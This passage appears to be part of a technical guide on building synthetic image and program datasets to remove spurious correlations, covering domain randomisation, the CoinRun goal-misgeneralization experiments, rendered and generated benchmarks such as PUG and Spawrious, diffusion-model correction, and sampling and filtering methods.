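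In practice they train a network to predict the label and penalise it when the label and the summary together give any information about the nuisance. A second network estimates the amount of information. This condition is stricter than the original because training could otherwise get stuck on a useless summary. For example, a summary that recorded only whether there was snow in the picture would meet the original condition, since snow doesn't predict the label in balanced data.

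Puli and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with two measurements, the label minus the nuisance and the label plus the nuisance, each with some noise. Adding the two cancels the nuisance, and a rule based on the sum gets 62% right. Ordinary training scored 39% when the link between the label and the nuisance was reversed, and both versions of their method scored 58%.

A designer who uses ordinary training on synthetic data can at least check worst-group accuracy, which is 0% in the brightness example even though the data are balanced.

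### Augmentation as a simulated intervention

Often the designer can't regenerate a scene but can edit the finished picture, for example by rotating it or shifting its colours. Ilse and colleagues set out when such an edit amounts to an intervention. Editing the picture must give the same result as changing the nuisance factor before taking the picture, with everything that bears on the label left alone:

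edit(picture(nuisance, core)) = picture(new nuisance, core)

Rotating a scan of a handwritten digit passes this test if the nuisance is the angle of the paper, because turning the paper before scanning would have the same effect. Randomly changing the hue passes if the nuisance is colour and colour has no bearing on the label.

They also propose a way to choose edits, which requires training data from several *domains*, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons. For each candidate edit, the designer trains a classifier on edited pictures to tell which domain a picture came from. The edit whose classifier is least accurate has removed the most information about the domain. The designer selects that edit, along with any others whose results are statistically indistinguishable from it.

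Ilse and colleagues tried ten edits on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. The procedure selected changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. A network trained with these edits on three of the styles and tested on the fourth averaged 74.9% accuracy, compared with 67.1% without any edits. Accuracy rose most on sketches, from 54.1% to 72.2%. On a dataset of digits whose colour predicted the label in training but usually indicated the wrong label in the test, accuracy rose from 17.1% to 74.1%.

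The procedure measures only how much information about the domain an edit removes. Painting every picture black would therefore score best, even though it would also remove the information about the label. The designer has to restrict the list beforehand to edits that leave the core feature readable, and Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that this takes prior knowledge.

An imperfect choice of which correlations to break can still help. In an experiment on an artificial dataset with five nuisance features and five useful ones, adding random noise to at least three of the nuisance features gave a lower error than adding none, even when some of the useful features received noise too.

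### Randomising a simulator

In a simulator, the designer can change a factor before the program renders the image. Roboticists use this for *domain randomisation*, which means training on scenes where properties that should not affect the decision vary at random. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) describes it in terms close to those of Puli and colleagues: the program samples the relevant properties, such as an object's position, independently of the irrelevant ones, such as its texture.

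An early success came from Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network on rendered pictures to find objects on a table and then tested it on 480 real webcam images. Their list of factors shows how selective the randomisation was:

| Factor | What Tobin and colleagues did |
|---|---|
| Colours and textures | Drew plain colours, gradients and checks at random for objects, table, floor and robot |
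| Lights | Varied their number, position, direction and shininess |
| Other objects on the table | Added up to ten, with random shapes and positions |
| Camera | Moved it within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm, turned it slightly and varied its field of view |
| Size and shape of the target object | Kept them |
| Height of the table | Kept it fixed |

Because any object could have any colour, the network had to recognise its target by size and shape. The table stayed at one height because a single picture from an uncalibrated camera doesn't give enough information to find an object's position in three dimensions. Although none of the training pictures looked realistic, the network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulated pictures.

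Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* why realism mattered so little. The random textures are interventions, and a network can learn not to depend on a factor that varies in training, even if the variation is unrealistic. They argue that an intervention is safe if it changes neither the reward for each action nor what happens next. If the task is to reach the red target, for example, repainting the table is safe but repainting the target is not.

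They also doubted that variation alone was enough, so they added an invariance objective. It trains the network to represent two pictures similarly if the robot would receive the same reward and face the same future in both, however different the pictures look. In simulated scenes that the robot arms had not encountered in training, this generally worked better than random variation alone, although every method performed poorly at opening a window.

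The method succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts to touch a target with a real robot arm. A version that also penalised differences in error between environments succeeded in 7, and a method with random variation but no invariance objective succeeded in 5. With ten attempts each, the differences could easily be due to chance, so the simulated results are better evidence.

### The coin at the end of the level

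If the generator holds a factor fixed, varying many others doesn't help with it. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game, to test whether agents can cope with new levels. An *agent* is a program that learns by trial and error to collect reward. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the right end, which is the only source of reward. A program can generate as many levels as anyone wants.

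In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 game levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, so going to the coin and going right earned the same reward. When they then placed the coin at random, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The end wall had also been next to the coin, so the agent might have learned to look for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and each time kept moving right, through it.

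An average success rate can hide the failure because the coin often lies on the agent's path. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of the levels with randomly placed coins, but a baseline agent got it 55.5% of the time. The small difference may come from better skill at avoiding hazards, since the trained agent didn't seek out the coin and moved right past it.

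Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and that a larger share helped more. In Waterbirds, about 5% of the pictures break the pattern, yet models trained in the ordinary way still do badly on them. One possible reason is that 2% of 100,000 levels is about 2,000 different exceptions, whereas Waterbirds has only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land. This is only a guess, because the tasks differ in many other ways.

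*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper with a similar title, reports another simple fix for CoinRun. Placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in a level. This doesn't work in every game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze and then widened the area where the cheese could appear. The agent kept relying on the corner until the area was quite large.

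In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it picked the gem 89% of the time. Both choices are consistent with the training levels, where colour and shape always went together. If the designer wants the agent to seek lines, some training levels need lines of other colours, or yellow objects that earn no reward.

Even the ratio of one object to another can create a misleading correlation. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests in levels with twice as many chests as keys. Each chest used up a key, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key, though it could use only half of them. A list of factors should therefore include the number of each object in a level.

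### Losing useful cues by varying too much

Randomising everything can reduce accuracy, though it is tempting after CoinRun. When Ilse and colleagues tried something close to this by applying all ten of their edits at once, accuracy on PACS fell from 74.9% to 58.8%, well below the 67.1% they got with no edits.

Random rotation alone caused a drastic drop in performance on PACS. Ilse and colleagues think that a model trained without rotation uses the fact that people and animals are usually upright. Rotation passes the common test of whether an edit preserves the label, since a rotated horse is still a horse. But it broke a correlation that would have held when the model was used, because horses are usually upright in photographs, paintings and sketches.

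A simulator that randomises object sizes can destroy a cue in the same way. An object's width in an image is proportional to its real width divided by its distance from the camera. If a cube 5 cm wide appears 50 pixels wide at 100 cm, and every cube the robot will handle is 5 cm wide, then a width of 50 pixels always means a distance of 100 cm. If the designer instead draws cube widths at random between 4 and 6 cm, the same 50 pixels could mean any distance from 80 to 120 cm.

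The network could still use other cues, such as how high the cube appears in the picture, if the table is always at the same level. If the designer also randomises the table's height, that cue becomes unreliable too. The network can then do no better than predict an average distance, and it will be wrong about cubes whose size was known all along. But if the robot will meet cubes of many sizes, the training data should include that variation, and the designer may need a second camera.

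An object resting on a table touches its shadow, while one held above the table usually doesn't. Moving the lamp changes the shadow's length and direction but preserves this relation, so the designer can safely randomise the lamp's position. Drawing the shadow at a random place would remove the relation, and with it a useful clue to whether the object is on the table.

It is therefore usually better to randomise a cause and let the simulator compute its effects. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) make a related argument about self-driving cars in *Seeing is not Believing*. Traffic is usually heavy by day and sparse at night because of when people travel, so a car may learn to link traffic with brightness and fail when a special event fills the roads after dark.

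One standard defence is to train for the worst case within a set distance of the training conditions, the same in every direction. Ding and colleagues argue that a small distance doesn't cover busy traffic at night, while a large one includes so many other cases that the car becomes too cautious. They instead vary the hidden cause, here human activity, which changes the traffic but not the daylight. Their method outperformed every alternative they tested on eight driving and robot-manipulation tasks. Mozifian and colleagues warn that varying even the right factors by too much or too little can make a robot perform worse in the real world.

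## Choosing an image generator

Once the designer has decided which factors to vary, they need a generator that can vary each one without changing the others. The main options are a rendering engine, a tool that edits part of a real photograph (for example, everything behind the bird), and a text-to-image model, which makes a whole picture from a written description, called a *prompt*.

Suppose the designer wants more pictures of waterbirds on land:

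| | Rendering engine | Editing a photograph | Text-to-image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label correct by construction? | Yes, because the program placed that bird in the scene | Yes, if the edit leaves the bird alone | No, the picture may show a different bird or none |
| How exactly can the designer set the background? | Exactly, if someone has built it | Roughly, but the bird can stay the same | Roughly, and the bird may change too |
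| Realism | Good in modern game engines, but short of a photograph | High, since part of the picture is a photograph | High |
| Cost | High at the start, low per picture | Requires photographs and an outline of each bird | Low at the start, but someone has to weed out the failures |

A model may be able to tell any of these pictures from untouched photographs, which matters if the designer mixes the two.

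### Exact settings in a rendering engine

*PUG* (2023), short for Photorealistic Unreal Graphics, is a family of datasets made with Unreal Engine, which studios use for video games and films. Researchers at Meta and Mila, a Canadian institute, bought or downloaded three-dimensional models of animals, objects and places and built scenes from them. A user lists the animal, background, size and other settings in a short file, and the engine renders the picture. Each picture took about a second on one graphics processor, and the researchers rendered about 200,000 in an hour with 64 processors.

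One of the datasets, PUG: Animals, contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 surface textures and 4 camera angles:

70 × 64 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 215,040 pictures

The background therefore gives no information about the animal. The same three-dimensional elephant also appears on every background. If a classifier recognises it on a road but not in a museum, the background must be the cause. In collected photographs, the elephants would differ as well as the backgrounds.

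The researchers used this dataset to test how well ResNet-50, a standard image network, recognises animals on new backgrounds. Trained on 50 backgrounds and tested on the other 14, it reached 80% accuracy. Accuracy fell considerably when they trained it on only 30. Showing a few animals on every background during training, while keeping the rest on the original ones, lowered accuracy on the combinations left out of training. Perhaps the network learned to associate the extra backgrounds with the few animals that appeared on them. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because showing ten animals in every texture made the network better at recognising the others in unfamiliar textures.

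A second dataset, PUG: ImageNet, is used to test existing classifiers on 151 kinds of object, with images that vary one factor at a time. The table shows some of the results. ViT and Swin are newer network designs than ResNet.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet photographs | Rendered, varying background | Rendered, varying texture | Rendered, varying light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5% | 29.5% | 27.0% | 13.6% |
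| Swin | 83.6% | 42.0% | 40.1% | 19.1% |
| ViT-Base | 84.3% | 26.6% | 28.5% | 4.1% |
| ViT-Large | 85.8% | 34.6% | 42.9% | 8.9% |

ViT-Base was slightly better than Swin on photographs but much worse on every rendered test. Across all the models, *PUG* found no statistically significant relationship between accuracy on photographs and accuracy on the rendered tests. The differences between models are more informative than the low scores, because the classifiers were trained on photographs and some of the drop from 81.5% to 29.5% may come from the rendered look rather than the backgrounds.

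The study also covered nine models that match images with text, each of which turns a picture into a list of numbers. Swapping one background for another shifted these numbers in a similar direction regardless of the animal, with an average cosine similarity of 0.78, where 1 means the same direction. Changing the animal's size did not shift them in a consistent direction (0.06).

Models of this kind did badly at choosing between two captions that differed only in position, such as an animal on the left or on the right. With one animal in the picture, they were right 47% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training CLIP, a widely used model of this type, on about 250,000 further rendered pictures with captions raised its average score on another benchmark by 8 points, but its accuracy on left and right only rose from 49.8% to 50.8%. The other benchmark includes questions that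 a model can answer without the picture, such as whether the horse is eating the grass or the grass is eating the horse. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The experiment shows that a model can train on exactly controlled pictures without learning the intended property.

Rendering is less convenient for varying the core feature. PUG: ImageNet uses 724 3D models for 151 kinds of object, or about five of each. A designer could place five duck models against any number of backgrounds, but a classifier trained on the images might learn to recognise only those five rather than ducks in general.

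### Dog breeds from written prompts

A text-to-image model can draw a new duck every time. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, used one to make a benchmark of about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds. They built it in four steps:

1. They wrote a prompt template with slots for the dog's fur, breed and pose, the location and the time of day.
2. A program filled the slots, asking for example for a brown corgi sitting in the jungle on a foggy day.
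3. Stable Diffusion v1.4, an openly available text-to-image model, made a picture from each prompt.
4. Another model wrote a caption for each picture, and the program discarded pictures whose captions lacked important keywords such as "dog".

The final caption check was necessary because Stable Diffusion sometimes left the dog out of the image. A caption that mentions a dog doesn't confirm its breed, so a few labels may be wrong.

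The benchmark has two designs, each at three levels of difficulty. In the *one-to-one* design, each breed has its own usual background. This is the hard version:

| Breed | Usual background in training | Other background in training | Background in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle | Beach | Mountain |
| Dachshund | Mountain | Beach | Snow |
| Labrador | Snow | Beach | Desert |
| Corgi | Desert | Beach | Jungle |

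The training pictures come in two sets, called *environments*. In one, 97% of each breed's pictures show its usual background, and in the other, 87% do. A training method can use this difference as a sign that the correlation between breed and background is unstable.

A rule that uses only the background would have to guess among four breeds for dogs on the beach. Its accuracy would be 97% + 3%/4 = 97.75% in one environment and 87% + 13%/4 = 90.25% in the other. In the test it would score 0%, because every dog appears on another breed's usual background.

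In the *many-to-many* design, a group of breeds shares a group of backgrounds. Lynch and colleagues compare this to animals that migrate. In the hard version, bulldogs and dachshunds are on the beach in one training environment and in the snow in the other, while Labradors and corgis are on mountains in the first and in the desert in the second. In the test, the two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds.

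The background only narrows the answer to two breeds, so a model that used only the background would be right half the time in training. But a model could use the background to pick the pair and the dog's body to pick the breed within the pair, and it would then score 100% in training and 0% in the test. The many-to-many design shows that a model can learn real differences between breeds and still depend on a shortcut. Every training picture also fits the link between breed pair and background, so there are no exceptions to reweight.

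Lynch and colleagues tested six training methods. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on the hard versions and its average accuracy over all six. Random guessing would give 25%.

| Method | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.3% | 58.7% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 77.0% | 60.9% | 72.6% |
| IRM | 74.9% | 60.9% | 71.9% |
| CORAL | 79.7% | 68.0% | 77.5% |
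| CausIRL | 80.4% | 68.9% | 77.2% |
| MMD-AAE | 72.7% | 54.4% | 70.2% |

IRM looks for features for which the same final layer works best in every environment. The last three methods train the network to represent pictures from different environments similarly. All six methods reached 98% to 99% accuracy on new pictures with the same backgrounds as in training. This also suggests that most labels are right, since the network can't tell a bulldog from a dachshund by the background in the many-to-many design.

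CORAL and CausIRL did best here, but the ranking depends on the network. MMD-AAE had the highest average with the smaller ResNet-18 and nearly the lowest with ResNet-50. The many-to-many design isn't always harder than one-to-one. In the easy versions, ordinary training scored 83.8% on many-to-many and 77.5% on one-to-one. Lynch and colleagues chose the difficulty levels by how well ordinary training did, and they offer no theory of why some pairings of breeds and backgrounds are harder than others.

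### Correlations the generator has learned

Lynch and colleagues wanted correlations in their data, but a designer who wants to remove them has to deal with those the generator has learned. For example, an image model may add a pond to a picture of a duck. Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020) point out in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* that adding ordinary generated pictures to a dataset enlarges it but leaves its correlations in place.

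They measured such correlations in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Nobody had recorded the viewpoint or background of each photograph, so they used BigGAN, a model that turns a category and a list of random numbers into a picture. Changing these numbers, or others inside the model, in a particular direction can turn the camera or alter the background. The space of possible values is called the model's *latent space*. The test went as follows:

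1. Generate pictures and shift each one by a known amount along several such directions.
2. Train a network to work out the shifts from the pictures.
3. Use that network to estimate the corresponding values for real photographs.
4. Train a classifier to predict the category from these estimates alone.

If the nuisance factors had no link to the label, the last classifier would do no better than chance. It did up to eight times better, though that may still be a low accuracy (8% if there are 100 categories). Mao and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound because BigGAN may capture only some of the nuisance factors. But the network in step 2 takes the whole picture as input, so its estimates may contain some information about the object, which would make the correlation look stronger than it is.

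To break the correlations, the researchers moved generated pictures by random amounts along 60 directions while keeping the category fixed. They drew the amounts the same way for every category, so the shifts carried no information about the label. They then added the pictures to ImageNet and tested the trained networks on ObjectNet, a set of photographs taken with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints.

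| Training pictures | ResNet-18 on ObjectNet | ResNet-152 on ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 20.5% | 30.0% |
| With ordinary BigGAN pictures | 20.6% | 33.2% |
| With shifted BigGAN pictures | 22.1% | 34.5% |

Shifting the generated pictures added only 1.3 to 1.5 points over using ordinary ones. The benefit was larger on photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage, where shifted pictures cut ResNet-18's error score from 87.2 to 74.7. Ordinary BigGAN pictures cut it only to 86.5.

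This method gives the designer limited control. The directions come from an analysis of how BigGAN's pictures vary, so there may not be one that replaces a pond with a car park. Mao and colleagues also tried to find the latent numbers for real photographs so they could shift those too, but BigGAN couldn't reproduce the photographs well enough.

A designer can also correct the generator itself. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (Sakurai and Yamanishi, 2026) does this for *diffusion models*, which include Stable Diffusion. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. During training, it learns to predict the noise that has been added to pictures. If few of those pictures show a waterbird on land, its predictions for that combination will tend to be poor.

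One remedy is to train a new model with the weights that Puli and colleagues used, w = P(Y) ÷ P(Y | B). To avoid the cost of starting again, Sakurai and Yamanishi continue training the old model towards a corrected target:

target = old prediction + η × w × (true noise − old prediction)

The designer chooses the step size η. Suppose η = 0.1 and the old model predicts 0.6 where the true noise is 1.0. In the set of 2,000 bird photographs, a waterbird on land has a weight of 10, so its target is 0.6 + 0.1 × 10 × 0.4 = 1.0. A waterbird on water has a weight of about 0.53, so its target is only about 0.62. The model therefore changes most for the rare combination.

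Too large a step would overshoot. With η = 0.3, the target for the waterbird on land would be 1.8, further from the true noise than the old prediction. Sakurai and Yamanishi prove that the correction reduces the average error or leaves it unchanged if η is below 2 divided by the largest weight, which makes the limit 0.2 here. The proof holds even if the weights are only rough estimates. If the old model is already right on average, errors in the weights do no harm, and if it is wrong, any positive weight moves it in the right direction. They call this property "pseudo-doubly robust".

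The proof assumes unlimited data and a network that learns the target perfectly. The method also requires a record of every attribute that influences both the label and the picture, and at least some examples of each combination. On artificial data, it predicted noise about as well as a model trained from scratch for the balanced distribution. The tests on real data used law-school records and online comments, so the correction still needs testing on photographs.

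### Prompts the model doesn't follow

Even without a strong correlation, a text-to-image model may leave out part of what a prompt asks for. *PUG* gives this as a reason to prefer a rendering engine. The alternative is to generate extra images and discard the bad ones.

*DDB* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) does this when it replaces the object in a photograph and keeps the background. To turn a waterbird on water into a landbird on water, it first teaches Stable Diffusion a new word for landbirds by adjusting the numbers that represent the word until prompts containing it reproduce 20 to 40 sample pictures. A second model then outlines the waterbird, and Stable Diffusion fills the outline with a landbird. Filling in part of a picture this way is called *inpainting*.

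An ordinary classifier trained on the original photographs then checks each result. The method keeps a picture only if the classifier's confidence in "waterbird" falls below its average for waterbirds and the repainted area contributes enough to the answer "landbird". On Waterbirds, these checks removed 924 of 2,412 pictures, so the method made about 1.6 pictures for each one it kept.

The failure rate was higher on MetaShift, a set of about 1,000 training photographs in which cats appear with sofas and beds, and dogs with benches and bikes. When Yazdan Parast and colleagues turned 400 dog pictures into cat pictures, the checks removed 299 of the results. In many of the originals, the dog was very small or missing.

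Discarding failures raised worst-group accuracy from 91.3% to 93.0% on Waterbirds, from 81.7% to 85.8% on CelebA and from 80.6% to 81.2% on MetaShift. Without the new word, the method reached only 88.9% on Waterbirds.

Using an ordinary classifier to check the generated pictures is risky because it has learned the shortcut. Its confidence in "waterbird" may be so high whenever a picture contains water that a well-generated landbird doesn't lower it. The checks would then remove a picture that could have helped break the correlation. The confidence test is lenient, though, because confidence only has to fall just below the average.

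### Edits that change two things at once

An image generator told to put a photographed duck in a forest may also change the duck. *Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by cutting the animal out of the photograph and placing it in a generated scene. The animal itself doesn't change, so its label stays correct.

One way to choose which scenes to generate is to count which objects occur together. The dataset is represented as a graph, with a node for each label and each background object, and a line between two nodes records how many pictures contain both. The next step is to find groups of objects that occur with every label but at different rates. In Waterbirds, for example, "tree" and "forest" appear together in 855 pictures of landbirds and 17 of waterbirds. Balancing these counts would take 838 new pictures of waterbirds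 among trees.

The next table shows accuracy on only the Waterbirds pictures with unusual backgrounds. ALIA is an earlier method that uses a language model to generate descriptions of varied scenes and then edits whole pictures to match.

| Training data | Accuracy on unusual backgrounds |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 44.9% |
| With pictures from ALIA | 48.2% |
| With scenes chosen from the graph, editing the whole picture | 60.5% |
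| With scenes chosen from the graph, keeping the original bird | 69.3% |

Choosing scenes by counting gave better results than asking for variety. Keeping the bird intact added almost 9 points, which Chakraborty and colleagues attribute to avoiding edits that changed the bird.

Counting combinations also helps when a dataset has several nuisance factors. On UrbanCars, accuracy on the hardest test was 53.2% when each new picture combined an unusual background with an unusual object, and 51.3% when each had only one of the two. The difference is small, but it is in the direction expected from the Whac-a-Mole effect.

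The method needs a list of the objects in each picture, and it can find only correlations with objects on that list. It also treats every uneven combination as a bias, so a designer who wants the model to keep using some part of the scene has to take it off the list first. On a third dataset, accuracy rose until Chakraborty and colleagues had added about 1,000 generated pictures, then fell as they added more.

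### Nuisance factors without labels

In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) try to do without a list of nuisance factors. They use CLIP to turn each training picture into a list of numbers, then cluster pictures with similar numbers within each label. They assume that waterbirds on land will get similar numbers because they look alike, even though nobody has labelled the backgrounds. They give each cluster its own made-up word and fine-tune Stable Diffusion on prompts that combine the label with this word.

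The method then generates new pictures for each cluster in inverse proportion to its size. Suppose a set of 500 waterbird pictures has a cluster of 475 on water and one of 25 on land. The weights are 1/475 and 1/25, which give shares of 5% and 95%. Of 500 new pictures, 25 would show waterbirds on water and 475 would show them on land, so the combined set would have 500 of each.

With more clusters, the result is no longer exactly even, and the clustering may split near-identical pictures into several small clusters that each receive a large share. Luo and colleagues therefore merge clusters whose words have come to mean nearly the same thing. They acknowledge that a small cluster may also reflect an unusual pose or lighting rather than a spurious background.

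They also generate a small set with equal numbers of pictures for each merged cluster and use it for last-layer retraining. The table compares the published worst-group accuracy of their method with that of object replacement (Yazdan Parast and colleagues) and that of last-layer retraining on real photographs.

| Method | Nuisance labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
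| Ordinary training | None | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Last-layer retraining on photographs | Validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| Object replacement | Validation set | 93.0% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| Generation from clusters | None | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

Generating images improves little, if at all, on last-layer retraining when the designer has labelled photographs from every group, as in Waterbirds and CelebA. It helps more on MetaShift, where the validation set is small and the test set includes shelf backgrounds that never appear in training. Generating images from clusters is most useful when the designer has no nuisance labels.

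Generating pictures without choosing the combinations doesn't achieve this. When Luo and colleagues added unmodified Stable Diffusion pictures made from prompts such as "a photo of" a waterbird, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 73.2% to 70.5%. The same number of pictures targeted at small clusters raised it to 77.5%. This comparison used a single random seed, and ordinary training varied by about 4 points between runs, so neither change is conclusive on its own. Targeted pictures also did better than untargeted ones on CelebA and MetaShift, by 5.7 and 4.7 points.

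Most of the improvement came from the small balanced set. Luo and colleagues took a network trained only on the original Waterbirds photographs and retrained its last layer on 468 generated pictures, which raised worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 88.6%. Retraining on a similar number of real photographs, balanced by hand, gave 89.7%.

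## Setting how often each factor and combination appears

In their experiments, Luo and colleagues found the same image generator more useful when they chose which combinations of factor values it produced. A *sampler* is the rule that makes this choice by setting how often each value, and each combination of values, appears in the dataset. A designer can generate every combination equally often, draw each factor at random, or let the generator run and discard part of the output.

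### Grids and random draws

A full grid contains every combination the same number of times, as PUG: Animals does. No factor in it gives any information about another, even in combination with the rest. The drawback is size. Six factors with five values each have

5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 15,625

combinations, and a seventh factor would raise this to 78,125. At a second per picture, a rendering engine could produce the 15,625 in under five hours, but checking that many pictures from a text-to-image model by hand would take far longer.

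A much smaller set can look just as balanced. An orthogonal array of 25 of the 15,625 combinations contains every pair of values from any two factors exactly once. If one of the six factors is the label, none of the other five predicts it alone, but any two of them determine it, because each pair of values occurs in only one of the 25 combinations. A model could then predict the label from the background and the lighting.

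Drawing each factor independently at random avoids this and works for any number of factors. Some correlation will still arise by chance. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives the distribution of the squared correlation between two unrelated, normally distributed variables in a sample of size n. The squared correlation averages 1/(n − 1), so a typical chance correlation is about 1/√n.

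| Examples | Typical chance correlation | Largest among 1,000 unrelated features |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | About 0.34 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | About 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | About 0.01 |

If a designer tossed coins to choose the bird and the background in each of 2,000 pictures, a rule for predicting the bird from the background would typically be right about 49% or 51% of the time instead of 50%, which hardly matters. With 100 pictures, it could easily be right 55% of the time, as often as when the image model added ponds to 100 of the 2,000 pictures.

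The last column matters more, since a network can pick up thousands of features that nobody listed. It uses a formula from *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) for the largest chance correlation among many unrelated features. Combining features can produce even larger chance correlations. In one dataset of 90 people, predictions of a gene's activity from 25 measurements, chosen from 47,292, had a correlation of 0.92 with its actual activity. Fan and colleagues point out that this result is meaningful only if 25 unrelated measurements could not do as well by chance. A small synthetic dataset can therefore contain accidental cues even if the sampler works perfectly.

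Medical researchers face the same problem when they assign patients to treatments at random. In *Rerandomization to improve covariate balance in experiments*, Morgan and Rubin (2012) calculate that with ten unrelated patient characteristics and a 5% significance test, the chance that at least one looks unbalanced is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. They recommend setting a standard of balance in advance and redrawing the assignment until it meets that standard. When Rubin asked his advisor, Bill Cochran, what to do about an unlucky draw, Cochran asked why he hadn't blocked on the unbalanced variable, which means grouping patients by that variable and randomizing within each group.

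*Blocking* means fixing the numbers in advance. For the birds, the designer would make exactly 500 pictures in each of the four groups and draw the pose and lighting at random. Redrawing can then balance the remaining factors. It takes little computation if the designer checks the list of settings before generating any pictures, but it doesn't work well with many factors. *Pairwise Sequential Randomization and Its Properties* (2016) notes that the probability of an acceptable draw falls drastically as the number of variables grows. Researchers can also correct for imbalance in the analysis, as *Does Rerandomization Help Beyond Covariate Adjustment?* (2025) discusses. The nearest equivalent in training is to reweight the examples.

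### Filtering what the generator produces

A designer can't set some properties directly. A grammar that assembles computer programs at random may have no setting for program length, because length depends on many separate random choices. *CircuitSynth* (2026) describes a similar problem with language models, which tend to produce common patterns too often even with prompts meant to add variety. In these cases, the designer can generate examples first and filter them afterwards.

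Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, proposed a simple algorithm for this. The designer picks a property with a limited number of values, such as program length. The generator makes an example, and the algorithm keeps it with probability

g = (share of the rarest value + ε) ÷ (share of this example's value + ε)

The shares are running frequencies among all examples generated so far, including discarded ones. The designer sets ε to zero or a small positive number.

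Suppose a grammar produces 60% short programs, 30% medium ones and 10% long ones.

| Length | Share generated | Kept with ε = 0 | Final share | Kept with ε = 0.025 | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% | 0.1/0.6 = 1/6 | 33% | 0.125/0.625 = 20% | 36% |
| Medium | 30% | 0.1/0.3 = 1/3 | 33% | 0.125/0.325 = 38% | 34% |
| Long | 10% | 0.1/0.1 = 1 | 33% | 0.125/0.125 = 100% | 30% |

With ε = 0, the algorithm keeps 30% of the programs, because it keeps the same number of each length as there are of the rarest length, which makes up 10% of the total. With ε = 0.025, it keeps about 34%, and the distribution of lengths is slightly uneven.

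A positive ε helps more when a value is very rare. If only 0.01% of the programs were long and 39.99% were medium, the algorithm with ε = 0 would need over 3,300 draws for each program it kept. With ε = 0.025 it would need about 21, but only 0.2% of the final programs would be long. Shin and colleagues prove that the average number of draws never exceeds 1 + 1/ε, or 41 for ε = 0.025. With ε = 0, the algorithm keeps nothing until every value has appeared at least once, so it would never keep a program if the generator couldn't produce one of the values.

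### Coverage and independence

Making a variable's distribution uniform gives *coverage*, meaning the model sees enough examples of every value, but it doesn't remove the variable's correlation with the label. The 2,000 collected bird photographs already have a uniform background, with 1,000 on water and 1,000 on land. Applying the algorithm to the background would keep all of them, and the background would still predict the label 95% of the time. Similarly, the number of rules can be uniformly distributed across a set of logic problems and still predict the answer.

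A variable can also be independent of the label without being uniform. If a dataset had 900 waterbirds and 900 landbirds on water and 100 of each on land, the background would carry no information about the type of bird, but the model would have few pictures of birds on land to learn from.

The designer can get both by filtering on the label and the background together. Suh and Timen point out in *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis* (2020) that the algorithm works for combinations of variables as well as single ones. In the bird photographs, each large group makes up 47.5% of the pictures and each small one 2.5%. The algorithm would keep every picture in the small groups and one in 19 in the large ones, leaving 10% of the total. A generator with the same proportions would have to make 20,000 pictures to yield a balanced set of 2,000, so setting the background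 directly is much more efficient where the generator allows it.

Filtering on more variables at once usually makes the rarest combination rarer and the process slower. A designer who only wants to remove the correlation, as in Puli and colleagues' nuisance-randomised distribution, can leave some backgrounds more common than others.

### Which variable should be uniform?

Making one variable uniform can make another very uneven. Arithmetic problems are a clear example because a program can generate any number of them with correct answers.

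In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to add numbers of up to three digits. If both numbers are drawn uniformly from 0 to 999, only 100 of the 1,000,000 possible additions (0.01%) have two one-digit numbers. Additions with one or two carries are also more common than those with none or three. Lee and colleagues therefore built a set of 10,000 additions from all 100 one-digit additions, 900 two-digit additions and 9,000 three-digit additions, with about 2,500 for each number of carries. Accuracy improved in every category compared with random sampling, which had done relatively poorly even on two-digit additions.

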